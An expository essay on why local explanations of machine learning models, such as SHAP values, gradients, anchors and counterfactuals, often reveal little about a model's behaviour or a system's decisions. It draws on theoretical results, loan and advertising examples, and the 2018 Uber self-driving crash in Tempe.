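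The conclusion is sometimes right, as it is for the applicant's debt. It would be wrong for her missed payment, which had a Shapley value of −1.5 against the population of past applicants even though missed payments raise the score. Researchers make the same kind of inference. In a study of cancer trials quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

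### One value, opposite directions

Even when a model has a single feature x, the SHAP value for one case does not show how the output would change if x changed. Suppose x is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in the baseline population. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the model's output for the case minus its average output. Three models could have the outputs x, −x and always 0. At x = 0, all three have an output of 0, and their average outputs are also 0, so the SHAP value is 0 for all three. But if x increases, the first model's output rises, the second's falls, and the third's stays the same.

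This case is unusually awkward because x = 0 is exactly average. At x = 0.5, the three models get SHAP values of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which have the same signs as their slopes. But a reader can infer the sign of the slope from the SHAP value only if they know that the model is a straight line and that the case is above average. The curve 2 − 6x² also has an output of 0.5 at x = 0.5 and an average output of 0, so its prediction and SHAP value match those of the model x. But its slope there is −6, so increasing x lowers the output.

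Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such examples exist for any behaviour a reader might ask about, provided the attribution method is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

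Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature j increases, within a distance δ of the case. They look at the attribution and apply some rule to accept or reject the hypothesis "it rises". The rule can be as clever as they like, and it may involve tossing a coin. Two numbers from statistical testing measure how good it is:

specificity = the lowest chance of accepting "it rises" among models whose output does rise

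sensitivity = the lowest chance of rejecting "it rises" among models whose output falls

A person who ignores the explanation and rejects the hypothesis at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. However often they reject it, the two numbers add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat this:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

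The same bound applies to other pairs of hypotheses, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output changes".

The theorem's assumptions are fairly weak. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, and part of the baseline must lie farther than δ from the case. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. The theorem does not apply to someone who knows that the model is linear, because linear models do not meet it.

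The proof starts with a model that depends only on feature j and behaves as required near the case. Linearity and completeness together imply that the feature's attribution equals the output minus the average output. Changing the model outside the neighbourhood changes that average without affecting the model near the case, so the attribution can take any value. A model that rises near the case and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution, and a rule that uses only the attribution must treat them alike. For example, the curve 2 − 6x² has low outputs near −1 and 1 that bring its average down to 0, so its SHAP value matches that of the rising line.

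The argument does not apply to gradients, because they don't depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient reliably distinguishes a feature that affects the output from one that barely does, if the neighbourhood is small enough. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail at this however small the neighbourhood is.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether the problem arises in ordinary neural networks. They used five tabular datasets, including ones on credit approval and abalone age, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained the predictions for twenty randomly chosen test cases.

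To establish the model's true behaviour, the researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the model on 20 altered copies of the input. The recourse task was to tell whether raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and the rule was to recommend raising the feature if its attribution exceeded a threshold. The spurious-feature task was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparable tests. The rule for this task was to call the model sensitive if the attribution's absolute value exceeded a threshold. The researchers tried 40 thresholds for each task.

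SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated gradients generally did better with a baseline of each feature's lowest value than with zeros, but was often near chance with either. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance at some tasks and no better at others. On images, every method was close to chance. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they have little bearing on whether a saliency map can locate an object.

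These experiments tested one common way of reading attributions, and there may be a better one. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average (the person's value minus the average). If the person is below the average, a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative Shapley value, so a reader who used only the sign would often be wrong about the feature's effect. A reader who knew the averages could divide by the difference and recover the coefficient exactly. But they would also need to know that the model is close to linear, which a list of SHAP values doesn't show.

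### What an explanation rules out

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues leaves out gradients, anchors and counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues, in work first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026, developed a definition that applies to all of them. It starts with the set of functions that a person considers possible before seeing anything, such as all decision trees. (A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the same output to everyone who ends up in the same group, called a leaf.) The definition then compares two smaller sets:

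F_predict = the possible functions that give the same output for this case

F_explain = the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation would also be valid

If the two sets are identical, the explanation has added nothing. This happens when an explanation only repeats the score, even though such an explanation is perfectly faithful.

An explanation can shrink F_explain without being useful, because it may rule out only functions that nobody cares about. For example, a decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero for the applicant rules out trees whose output changes exactly at her feature values, but it does not narrow down how the tree scores anyone else.

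Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample S of other inputs and look at which combinations of outputs the functions in each set can produce on it. An explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

In words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation excludes at least one combination of outputs that the prediction alone had left open. This is a very low bar. An explanation passes even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around the case, as long as the region has some chance of containing another input. Their main results assume that features vary continuously, and they come in pairs:

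| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope; any polynomial | a function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes; a polynomial of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, interventional | a decision tree of any depth; a sum of such trees, one for each feature | a tree of limited depth |
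| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | (informative for all trees) | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | a tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | a tree of limited depth; a function with a limit on its slope, if the counterfactual's score is given too |
| Counterfactual, certainly the nearest | (informative for all these functions) | a tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function |

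If the slope can change arbitrarily fast, one can give any function the reported gradient by altering it only in a tiny neighbourhood of the case, without changing its outputs on the sample. Even tiny wiggles added to a straight line can make the gradient worthless. A limit on how fast the slope changes prevents this, because a slope that is steep at the case must then stay steep for some distance.

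SHAP uses a much larger part of the data, so its failure is more surprising. The SHAP values for a case depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the case. If features are continuous, hardly anyone shares an exact value. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore give every person in the sample their own tiny leaf, with any output, and still produce the required SHAP values through its outputs elsewhere. But a tree with at most K levels of questions has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and once it has used them all to fit a large sample, it cannot also match an arbitrary explanation.

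The result for sums of trees is the most striking because SHAP works as well as it can on these models. In a sum of separate effects, such as the loan formula, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, relative to that contribution's average. But if the effect of debt can jump up and down without limit, we can't infer its size at a debt level of 2.9 from its size at exactly 3.

How much an anchor reveals about other inputs depends on its precision. In the loan example, the lender refuses seven of the eight kinds of applicant with a debt level of 3 or more, so the rule "a debt level of at least 3" has a precision of seven in eight. This constrains the model, since at most one of the eight kinds can be an exception. With continuous features, the same precision leaves an eighth of the region for exceptions, and all the people on any finite list could fall in that eighth, whereas a precision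 of 1 leaves no such room.

A counterfactual gives the model's label at one other point. If that point is guaranteed to be the nearest one with a different label, the model must refuse everyone closer to the refused applicant, so the counterfactual gives the label across a whole region. The search methods people use in practice don't guarantee this, so the counterfactuals they find usually belong in the weaker row of the table.

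Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem. Günther and colleagues extended the negative results to any finite number of explanations, although for anchors only if the rules do not overlap. As before, a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy every explanation on a tiny part of the data, while its predictions on the rest could be anything. This affects the common practice of averaging SHAP values over a dataset to learn about a model as a whole.

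### Are these only worst cases?

One objection is that nobody deploys a model designed to defeat an explanation method, and the functions that training produces may be much better behaved than the ones in the proofs. Günther and colleagues accept part of this, saying that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. Their definition counts a function as excluded only if the explanation rules it out with certainty. They leave the question of which functions an explanation makes unlikely to future work.

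There is some evidence for the objection. The gradient and LIME beat chance on several of the tabular tasks, which they could not have done if trained networks changed direction at every step. *XAudit* (2022), which assumed that explanations were correct, studied how many queries an auditor needs to check a model's properties. Its worst-case results were discouraging for some types of explanation, but in average-case experiments, every type tested considerably reduced the number of queries.

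The objection is less convincing for SHAP, which came close to random guessing on ordinary networks. These had test accuracies of 80% or more on the classification tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyzed a family of very simple models with the output axⁿ − x, where a follows a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of plausible baselines, any complete and linear attribution had the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

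An even smaller example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Their model has two yes-or-no features and therefore only four possible inputs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case being explained is the top row. Changing feature 2 alone leaves the output at 1, while changing feature 1 alone raises it to 1.5, so only feature 1 makes a difference by itself. If all four inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Fixing feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and fixing it after feature 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes average to 0, which is feature 1's Shapley value. Feature 2's Shapley value is 0.25, because fixing it first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 and fixing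 it after feature 1 leaves the expected output at 1.

These Shapley values sum to 0.25, so anyone who knows that the output is 1 can work out that the average output is 0.75. But readers usually take the feature with the larger value to be the one that matters for this prediction, and in this model the opposite is true. Even when a model is simple enough for an explanation to reveal something about it, readers can still draw the wrong conclusion.

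The worst-case theorems show that an explanation alone cannot support a conclusion about other inputs, though they do not prove that a typical explanation misleads people. Anyone who draws such a conclusion is therefore also relying on an assumption about the model. That assumption may be reasonable for gradients on a small tabular model, but the experiments suggest that it often isn't for the usual reading of SHAP values.

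### Asking the model directly

For anyone who can run the model, testing other inputs directly is simpler. To find out whether a lower debt level would help the applicant, the lender can enter a debt level of 2 and see that the score falls to 7. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model at enough nearby points to answer it.

They calculated how many evaluations are enough to detect whether the output depends on a feature. The method is to try n random values of the feature within a distance δ and see whether the output moves. Let ε be the smallest change in output that matters, and suppose that the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the feature. Then the method never raises a false alarm, and

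sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This works because L limits how quickly the output can change. A bump of height ε must therefore be at least 2ε/L wide, so a random trial has a reasonable chance of landing on it. For L = 1, a 1% change in output and a 5% change in the feature, each trial has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and five trials detect it 92% of the time.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features and otherwise the same numbers, a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations. This is manageable for ten pixels of a suspected watermark on an X-ray but not for a whole image. The method also requires someone to know which features to test, as an engineer who suspects a watermark does.

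For people outside the company, who usually can't run the model, Günther and colleagues propose adding information about the model to the explanation, such as how deep its trees are or how quickly its output can change. Suppose the lender reports the counterfactual with a debt level of 2, gives its score of 7, and adds that the score never changes by more than 10 points per unit of distance. If debt and missed payments could take any value, the applicant would know that everyone less than 0.3 units from the counterfactual scores below 10 and gets the loan, instead of knowing the outcome only at the counterfactual itself.

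The additional information needed depends on the method. A limit on the slope is enough for a counterfactual with its score, but a gradient also needs a limit on how fast the slope changes. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients when the slope is limited. In every case, the recipient has to believe the company's statement about its own model.

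### Checking a provider's explanations from outside

A company might have reasons to give flattering explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example of an employer that screens job applications by machine and wants its hiring to look fair. The employer controls both the model and the explanation software. An outside auditor, or a group of applicants who pool what they received, might try to catch a false explanation by comparing it with the decisions made about other people.

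Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region where it is supposed to hold. Anchors fit this description directly, and gradients and LIME fit it if read as straight-line approximations near the case. SHAP doesn't fit, because its values do not correspond to any particular region. An auditor receives a random set of cases, with the model's label and the explanation for each, and must estimate how often an explanation is bad, meaning that its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of its region.

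The difficulty of auditing explanations depends on their locality, the share of the population that falls inside the smallest region an explanation covers. The number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to one divided by the locality. The applicant's anchor covers 30% of the population, so about 30 of every 100 applicants could be used to test it. If an explanation applies to one person in a million, the auditor will need data on millions of people to find a few who can confirm or contradict it. A matching upper bound shows that auditing is feasible when the regions are reasonably large.

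The region an explanation covers tends to be very small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data on three concentric spheres, where points on the middle sphere are labeled differently from the rest. For any case on the outer sphere, a straight-line explanation must either be wrong about at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That is one person in 19,683 for ten features and about one in 1.2 billion for twenty.

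The spheres are an artificial example, and the general lower bound is again a worst case. It shows only that any given auditor will fail on some model and some set of explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that anchors on tabular data with few features can be both useful and auditable. They expect the problem to be severe for images, where an explanation is so specific to one picture that it would hardly apply to any other. Even a successful audit would establish only that the explanations match the model locally, and they could still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users acting together can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs access to the model itself.

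### Replacing the model with one that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, developers should avoid this problem by training models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones.

Part of her argument is that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation of an opaque model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which can't trust it in any particular case.

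The argument works well against explanations that are meant to stand in for the model, but it is less convincing against other kinds. The applicant's Shapley values were exactly right, and so was the observation that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. Neither reproduces the formula 3a + b², but a statement about a function can be true without describing all of it. The more serious problem, which Günther and colleagues identified, is that such statements can be true and imply nothing about other inputs.

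Rudin's other main argument is that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data.

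Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can see from these rules exactly how the model treats everybody else.

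Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She admits that interpretable models can take much more computation and expertise to build, and that companies may lose their profits if anyone can copy the model.

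The evidence on accuracy mostly supports her. A later survey that restates her position, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), extends the claim to image recognition. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited. Finding a good interpretable model may require trying several methods. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best for classification. Methods that search for especially compact models took significantly longer to train. The study did not include opaque models, so it doesn't show how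 much accuracy one gives up by using an interpretable model.

Others defend approximate explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on doctors' explanations even though these often don't match how the doctors reached their judgements. They argue that an explanation can match a model imperfectly and still help a doctor predict what the model will do. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would respond to changes in the input. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also recommends keeping such explanations, but limiting their use and testing them empirically.

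Wang and Yin's result is evidence that some explanations teach people about other inputs, but it does not carry over to every form of explanation. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote up SHAP values as prose for forecasts of a household's electricity use. Language models standing in for non-expert readers then used the write-ups in five tasks, one of which was to predict how the forecast would respond to changed features. The write-ups did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks. Human readers might have done better, though fluent prose cannot add information that the SHAP values lack.

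Günther and colleagues' results give Rudin's position some support, since they suspect that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. But people may not be able to read a model that is simple in their sense. A neural network with a million weights might still have a known limit on how quickly its slopes change, and a gradient would then be informative about it. Conversely, people can inspect a sum of deep trees one feature at a time, by plotting each feature's effect as a curve, yet SHAP values for such a model can be uninformative. The developer can then publish the curves. For the loan formula, they are the line 3a and the curve b², and together they give the score of every possible applicant, whereas one applicant's Shapley values give a single point on each.

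## Does explaining the score explain the decision?

The curves 3a and b² don't show which applicants get a loan, because that also depends on the lender's cut-off of 10. Real systems, including the software around language models, usually have much more between an output and an action than a cut-off. Martens and colleagues point out that an AI system may use several models that predict different things. It may also have complex logic for turning predictions into actions, along with business rules, guard rails, and lists of cases that it always blocks or always allows.

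### From a score to an action

Cut-offs often depend on prices. Suppose a lender earns £130 on a £1,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses £600 if the borrower defaults. If the probability of default is p, lending makes money on average when

130 · (1 − p) > 600 · p

This holds when p is below about 18%, so the lender refuses an applicant whose probability of default is 20%. At a higher interest rate that earns £250, the limit rises to about 29% and the same applicant gets the loan, provided the higher rate doesn't itself make default more likely. Fernández-Loría and colleagues mention that a lender may accept someone with a fairly high probability of default for this reason. The model's output is 20% at both interest rates, so its explanation doesn't change.

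Business rules can make the score irrelevant to the decision. If the lender refuses everyone whose address is on a fraud list, it may turn down an applicant with a score of 0, and the SHAP values for her score will not reflect the list. The people who explain the score may not know the rule, for example, when one company calculates credit scores and many lenders apply their own rules to them.

Sometimes a person makes the final decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a field study of a radiology department where AI recommendations often conflicted with the doctors' judgement, and the doctors often relied on their own diagnoses. When a doctor does this, explaining the AI's recommendation does not explain the diagnosis the patient receives.

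*XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, distinguishes why an AI component made a recommendation from why the process is allowed to behave as it does. The second question includes, for example, why a case can bypass manual review and why the process escalates a problem only after three attempts. The answers are in the company's policies, and altering one customer's data and rerunning the model could not reveal them.

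### The largest share and no effect

Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed an example in which the most important feature for the score has no effect on the decision. A case has three features, A1, A2 and A3, and each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is

A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3

and the system acts, for instance by flagging a card payment, if the score is 1 or more. In this case all three features are present, so the score is 1 + 1 + 10 + 10 = 22 and the system acts.

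Against a baseline with none of the features, the Shapley values average the following rises in the score over all six orders:

| Order | Rise from A1 | Rise from A2 | Rise from A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A1, A3, A2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A2, A1, A3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A2, A3, A1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A3, A1, A2 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A3, A2, A1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 6 | 10 |

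A3 has the largest share because it adds 10 points for each of the other two features that is present. But either of those features alone brings the score to 1, which is enough for the system to act. If both are absent, the score is 0 with or without A3. A3 therefore never changes the decision.

Calculating Shapley values for the decision, with "act" counted as 1 and "don't act" as 0, avoids this mistake. A1 and A2 then get one half each, and A3 correctly gets 0. But these values still don't show how the features affect the decision.

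The loan refusal has the same problem. If the baseline is someone with no debt and no missed payments, the applicant's debt and her missed payment each have a Shapley value of one half for the refusal. With the cut-off of 10, the lender refuses her only because she has both, so removing either one would get her the loan. With a stricter cut-off of 3, the Shapley values would still be one half each, but either the debt or the missed payment would be enough for a refusal, so she would have to remove both.

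Fernández-Loría and colleagues give two more scoring formulas that lead to the same Shapley values for the decision. In every row of this table, all three features are present and the system acts if the score is 1 or more:

| Score | When the system acts | Shapley values for the decision | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 | A1 or A2 is present | ½, ½, 0 | Removing both A1 and A2 |
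| A1·A2 | A1 and A2 are both present | ½, ½, 0 | Removing either A1 or A2 |
| A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3 | All three are present, or only A1, or only A2 | ½, ½, 0 | Removing any one of the three |

With the last formula, A3 has a value of 0 even though removing it would reverse the decision. When A3 comes last in the order, it changes the decision from "don't act" to "act". When it comes second, it does the opposite, and when it comes first, it changes nothing. These effects average to zero over the six orders. But someone who has the other two features and wants to know whether A3 made a difference needs only its effect when it comes last.

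### Which facts changed the decision?

As a remedy, Fernández-Loría and colleagues apply counterfactuals to the whole system. They treat the system as one function C that takes a case I and returns a decision. Each feature has a replacement value that somebody has chosen in advance, such as the population average. I′(E) is the case after every feature in the set E has received its replacement value. The set E explains the decision if it meets two conditions:

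C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I)

C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every smaller set E′ within E

Replacing all the features in E changes the decision, but replacing only some of them does not. For the score of 22, the only such set is A1 and A2 together. These counterfactuals identify which features mattered. Unlike the nearest-point counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed, they do not find the smallest change in each feature that would have been enough to change the decision.

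The search for such sets starts by replacing the features that lower the score most. It replaces more features until the decision changes, checks whether a smaller set would also change it, and then looks for other sets. The search needs a score behind the decision to guide it, but that score can combine the outputs of several models.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared this method with SHAP on real data. They calculated the SHAP values for decisions where they could. In one study, they used 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a platform where individuals lend to one another. They trained a model on 70% of the loans and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a probability of default above 23%.

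The loan amount had the largest SHAP value in all four refusals examined. For one applicant, who had asked for $28,000, replacing that amount with the average was enough to reverse the refusal. Replacing the applicant's income also worked, but only together with another feature, such as the length of the credit history. The same features had the largest SHAP values for another applicant, but there were 15 ways to reverse that refusal, compared with six for the first applicant, and the two lists had only the loan amount in common.

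The researchers then looked only at this second applicant's income and loan amount, which an applicant might be able to change. Each had a SHAP value of one half, and changing either one was enough to get the loan. If the lender had set its cut-off 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have had to change both, but each SHAP value would still have been one half.

Systems with several models add another complication. In 1998, a veterans' organisation made its data available for a competition to choose which households to ask for donations by post. Like the winners, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used one model to predict the probability that a household would give and another to predict the amount. They multiplied the two predictions and selected the 5% of households with the highest expected donations.

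Explaining each model separately can leave a feature's effect on the product of their predictions unclear. Suppose a feature raises the probability of a gift from 4% to 5% and lowers the predicted amount from $20 to $15. The expected donation falls from 80 cents to 75 cents, so the feature counts against a mailing. The separate explanations show a positive effect in one model and a negative effect in the other, but they do not show which effect is larger in the product.

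For one household the system selected, the two models had only one of their five most important features in common. The household's average past gift had a negative SHAP value in the model that predicted the amount, yet it was in all six sets of features that would have reversed the selection. A feature for male veterans had one of the largest SHAP values but was in none of the six sets.

The examples of four loans and one household show that such mismatches occur in real data, but not how common they are. The comparison also favours counterfactuals because it judges both methods by whether they identify changes that would reverse the decision. That is a fair standard for explaining a decision, but SHAP does not calculate such changes.

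### Limits of the remedy

One decision can have many counterfactual explanations, and their number may grow exponentially with the number of features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest ranking the explanations by assigning a cost to changing each feature. For example, if a system warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack, assigning an infinite cost to changing his sex directs the search to changes in his habits instead.

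Ranking makes the list manageable, but whoever sets the ranking criteria controls which reasons people see. Martens and colleagues describe how a bank could abuse this. The bank tells an applicant that a higher income, a longer time in the job and a smaller loan would together have led to approval. It does not mention that being a man instead of a woman would have been enough. The explanation is true, but the applicant cannot tell from it that the bank left another one out.

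The choice of replacement values matters as much as the choice of baseline does for SHAP. The Lending Club applicant who wanted $28,000 had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also tried replacing each feature with the value they would expect for a similar applicant the system would approve. By that standard, the loan was $123 too large and the applicant's income was $32,568 too low. The loan amount no longer appeared in any explanation for the four refusals, and low income became the only explanation for three of them. The researchers suggest that averages may suit an investor who wants to know why a loan is a bad risk, while the second method may suit the applicant.

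People in the system are a more basic obstacle, because the method has to run the system many times on altered cases. This is possible with software, but harder when a loan officer reviews every large loan. The lender could in principle send the officer dozens of altered versions of the same file, but the officer might recognise the file or decide differently from one day to the next. In practice, the method explains only the recommendation the officer received.

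The method also changes only the facts about the person and keeps the system fixed. It can show that a smaller loan would have led to approval, but not that the lender's cut-off was too strict or that the fraud list contained a wrong address.

### When places are limited

A lender may have money for only a limited number of loans, and a university has a limited number of places. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave an example in 1981, which Haslanger (2015) discusses in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* A teacher decides in advance that one student in a class will get an A, 24 a B and 25 a C. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A.

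Garfinkel argues that the quality of Mary's exam does not adequately explain her A, because several students could have written original and thoughtful exams. Mary got the A because her exam was the best and the teacher had decided to give only one A. With the same exam, she would have got a B if somebody else had written a better one. Haslanger stresses that the students' grades are not independent. If they were, the 50 students could receive any of 3⁵⁰ combinations of grades, but the teacher's rule allows fewer than one in 200 million of them.

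Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, apply the example to machine learning and argue that the most important constraints on a model's behaviour are sometimes outside the model. A perfect account of how a model scored Mary's exam would not include the scores of the other 49 students, so it could not explain why she got an A.

*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes the same situation for loans. If a bank can lend to only k of its applicants, it ranks them and uses the kth-best applicant's score as the cut-off, so the cut-off depends on who applies.

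Suppose the lender that uses the formula 3a + b² has money for ten loans, and twenty people apply, one for each combination of missed payments and debt in the population. The ten lowest scores run from 0 to 9, so the lender refuses the applicant with a score of 12, as it did with the fixed cut-off of 10. Without her missed payment she would score 9, which was enough under the fixed cut-off. But now she would be one of three applicants with a score of 9, and only two loans would be left for them.

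Other applicants' improvements can keep her from getting a loan. If the two applicants who scored 10 each clear a missed payment, their scores fall to 7. Ten people then have scores of 7 or less and take all ten loans, so her 9 is not enough, even though the formula has not changed and her own record has improved. Shapley values with a population baseline compare her score with other people's average score, but the decision depends on the tenth-lowest score.

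Jabbari (2026) shows in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* that the cut-off can move in this way when many people follow the advice in their explanations, even if the scoring model stays the same. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) extends the problem to several providers with limited capacity. Advice that is best for each applicant considered alone may stop working once the other applicants are taken into account.

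Another of the studies by Fernández-Loría and colleagues also involved limited places. They imagined a company that wants to advertise to people over 50 and uses Facebook Likes to predict users' ages. The company shows the advert to the 1% of users with the highest predicted probability of being over 50, which in their data put the cut-off at 41.1%. One 34-year-old had a predicted probability of 42% and would have seen the advert. Removing a single Like, such as the one for Paul McCartney or the one for Elvis Presley, would have kept this user from seeing it.

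That explanation assumes the cut-off stays at 41.1%. This is safe for one user among hundreds of thousands, because one person's Likes hardly affect the ranking. It would be much less safe if many users near the cut-off removed a Like.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's records allowed its investigators to separate what the software had detected from what the car did:

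| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
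| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | No emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sound and a plan to slow down gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

The perception software detected the woman in time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Other software used the classification to predict her path. Whenever the classification changed, this software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It therefore repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

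A correct classification alone might not have been enough. The software did not assume that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the system had detected an object in the car's path and an imminent collision, although it had wrongly labelled the object a bicycle. It still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that second, the strongest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the system sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown.

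Uber relied on the operator to intervene in such an emergency. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators.

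Uber's system also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

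If an engineer had asked for a local explanation of the label "bicycle", a feature attribution might have highlighted the wheels and the frame. That could have been faithful to the model, since there really was a bicycle, and it might have helped the engineer find out why the software had failed to detect the person pushing it. But it would have included nothing about the discarded positions, the one-second delay, Volvo's disabled brakes or the operator's phone. The label was also the same at 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before the impact, although the system detected no danger at 2.5 seconds and an emergency at 1.2 seconds.

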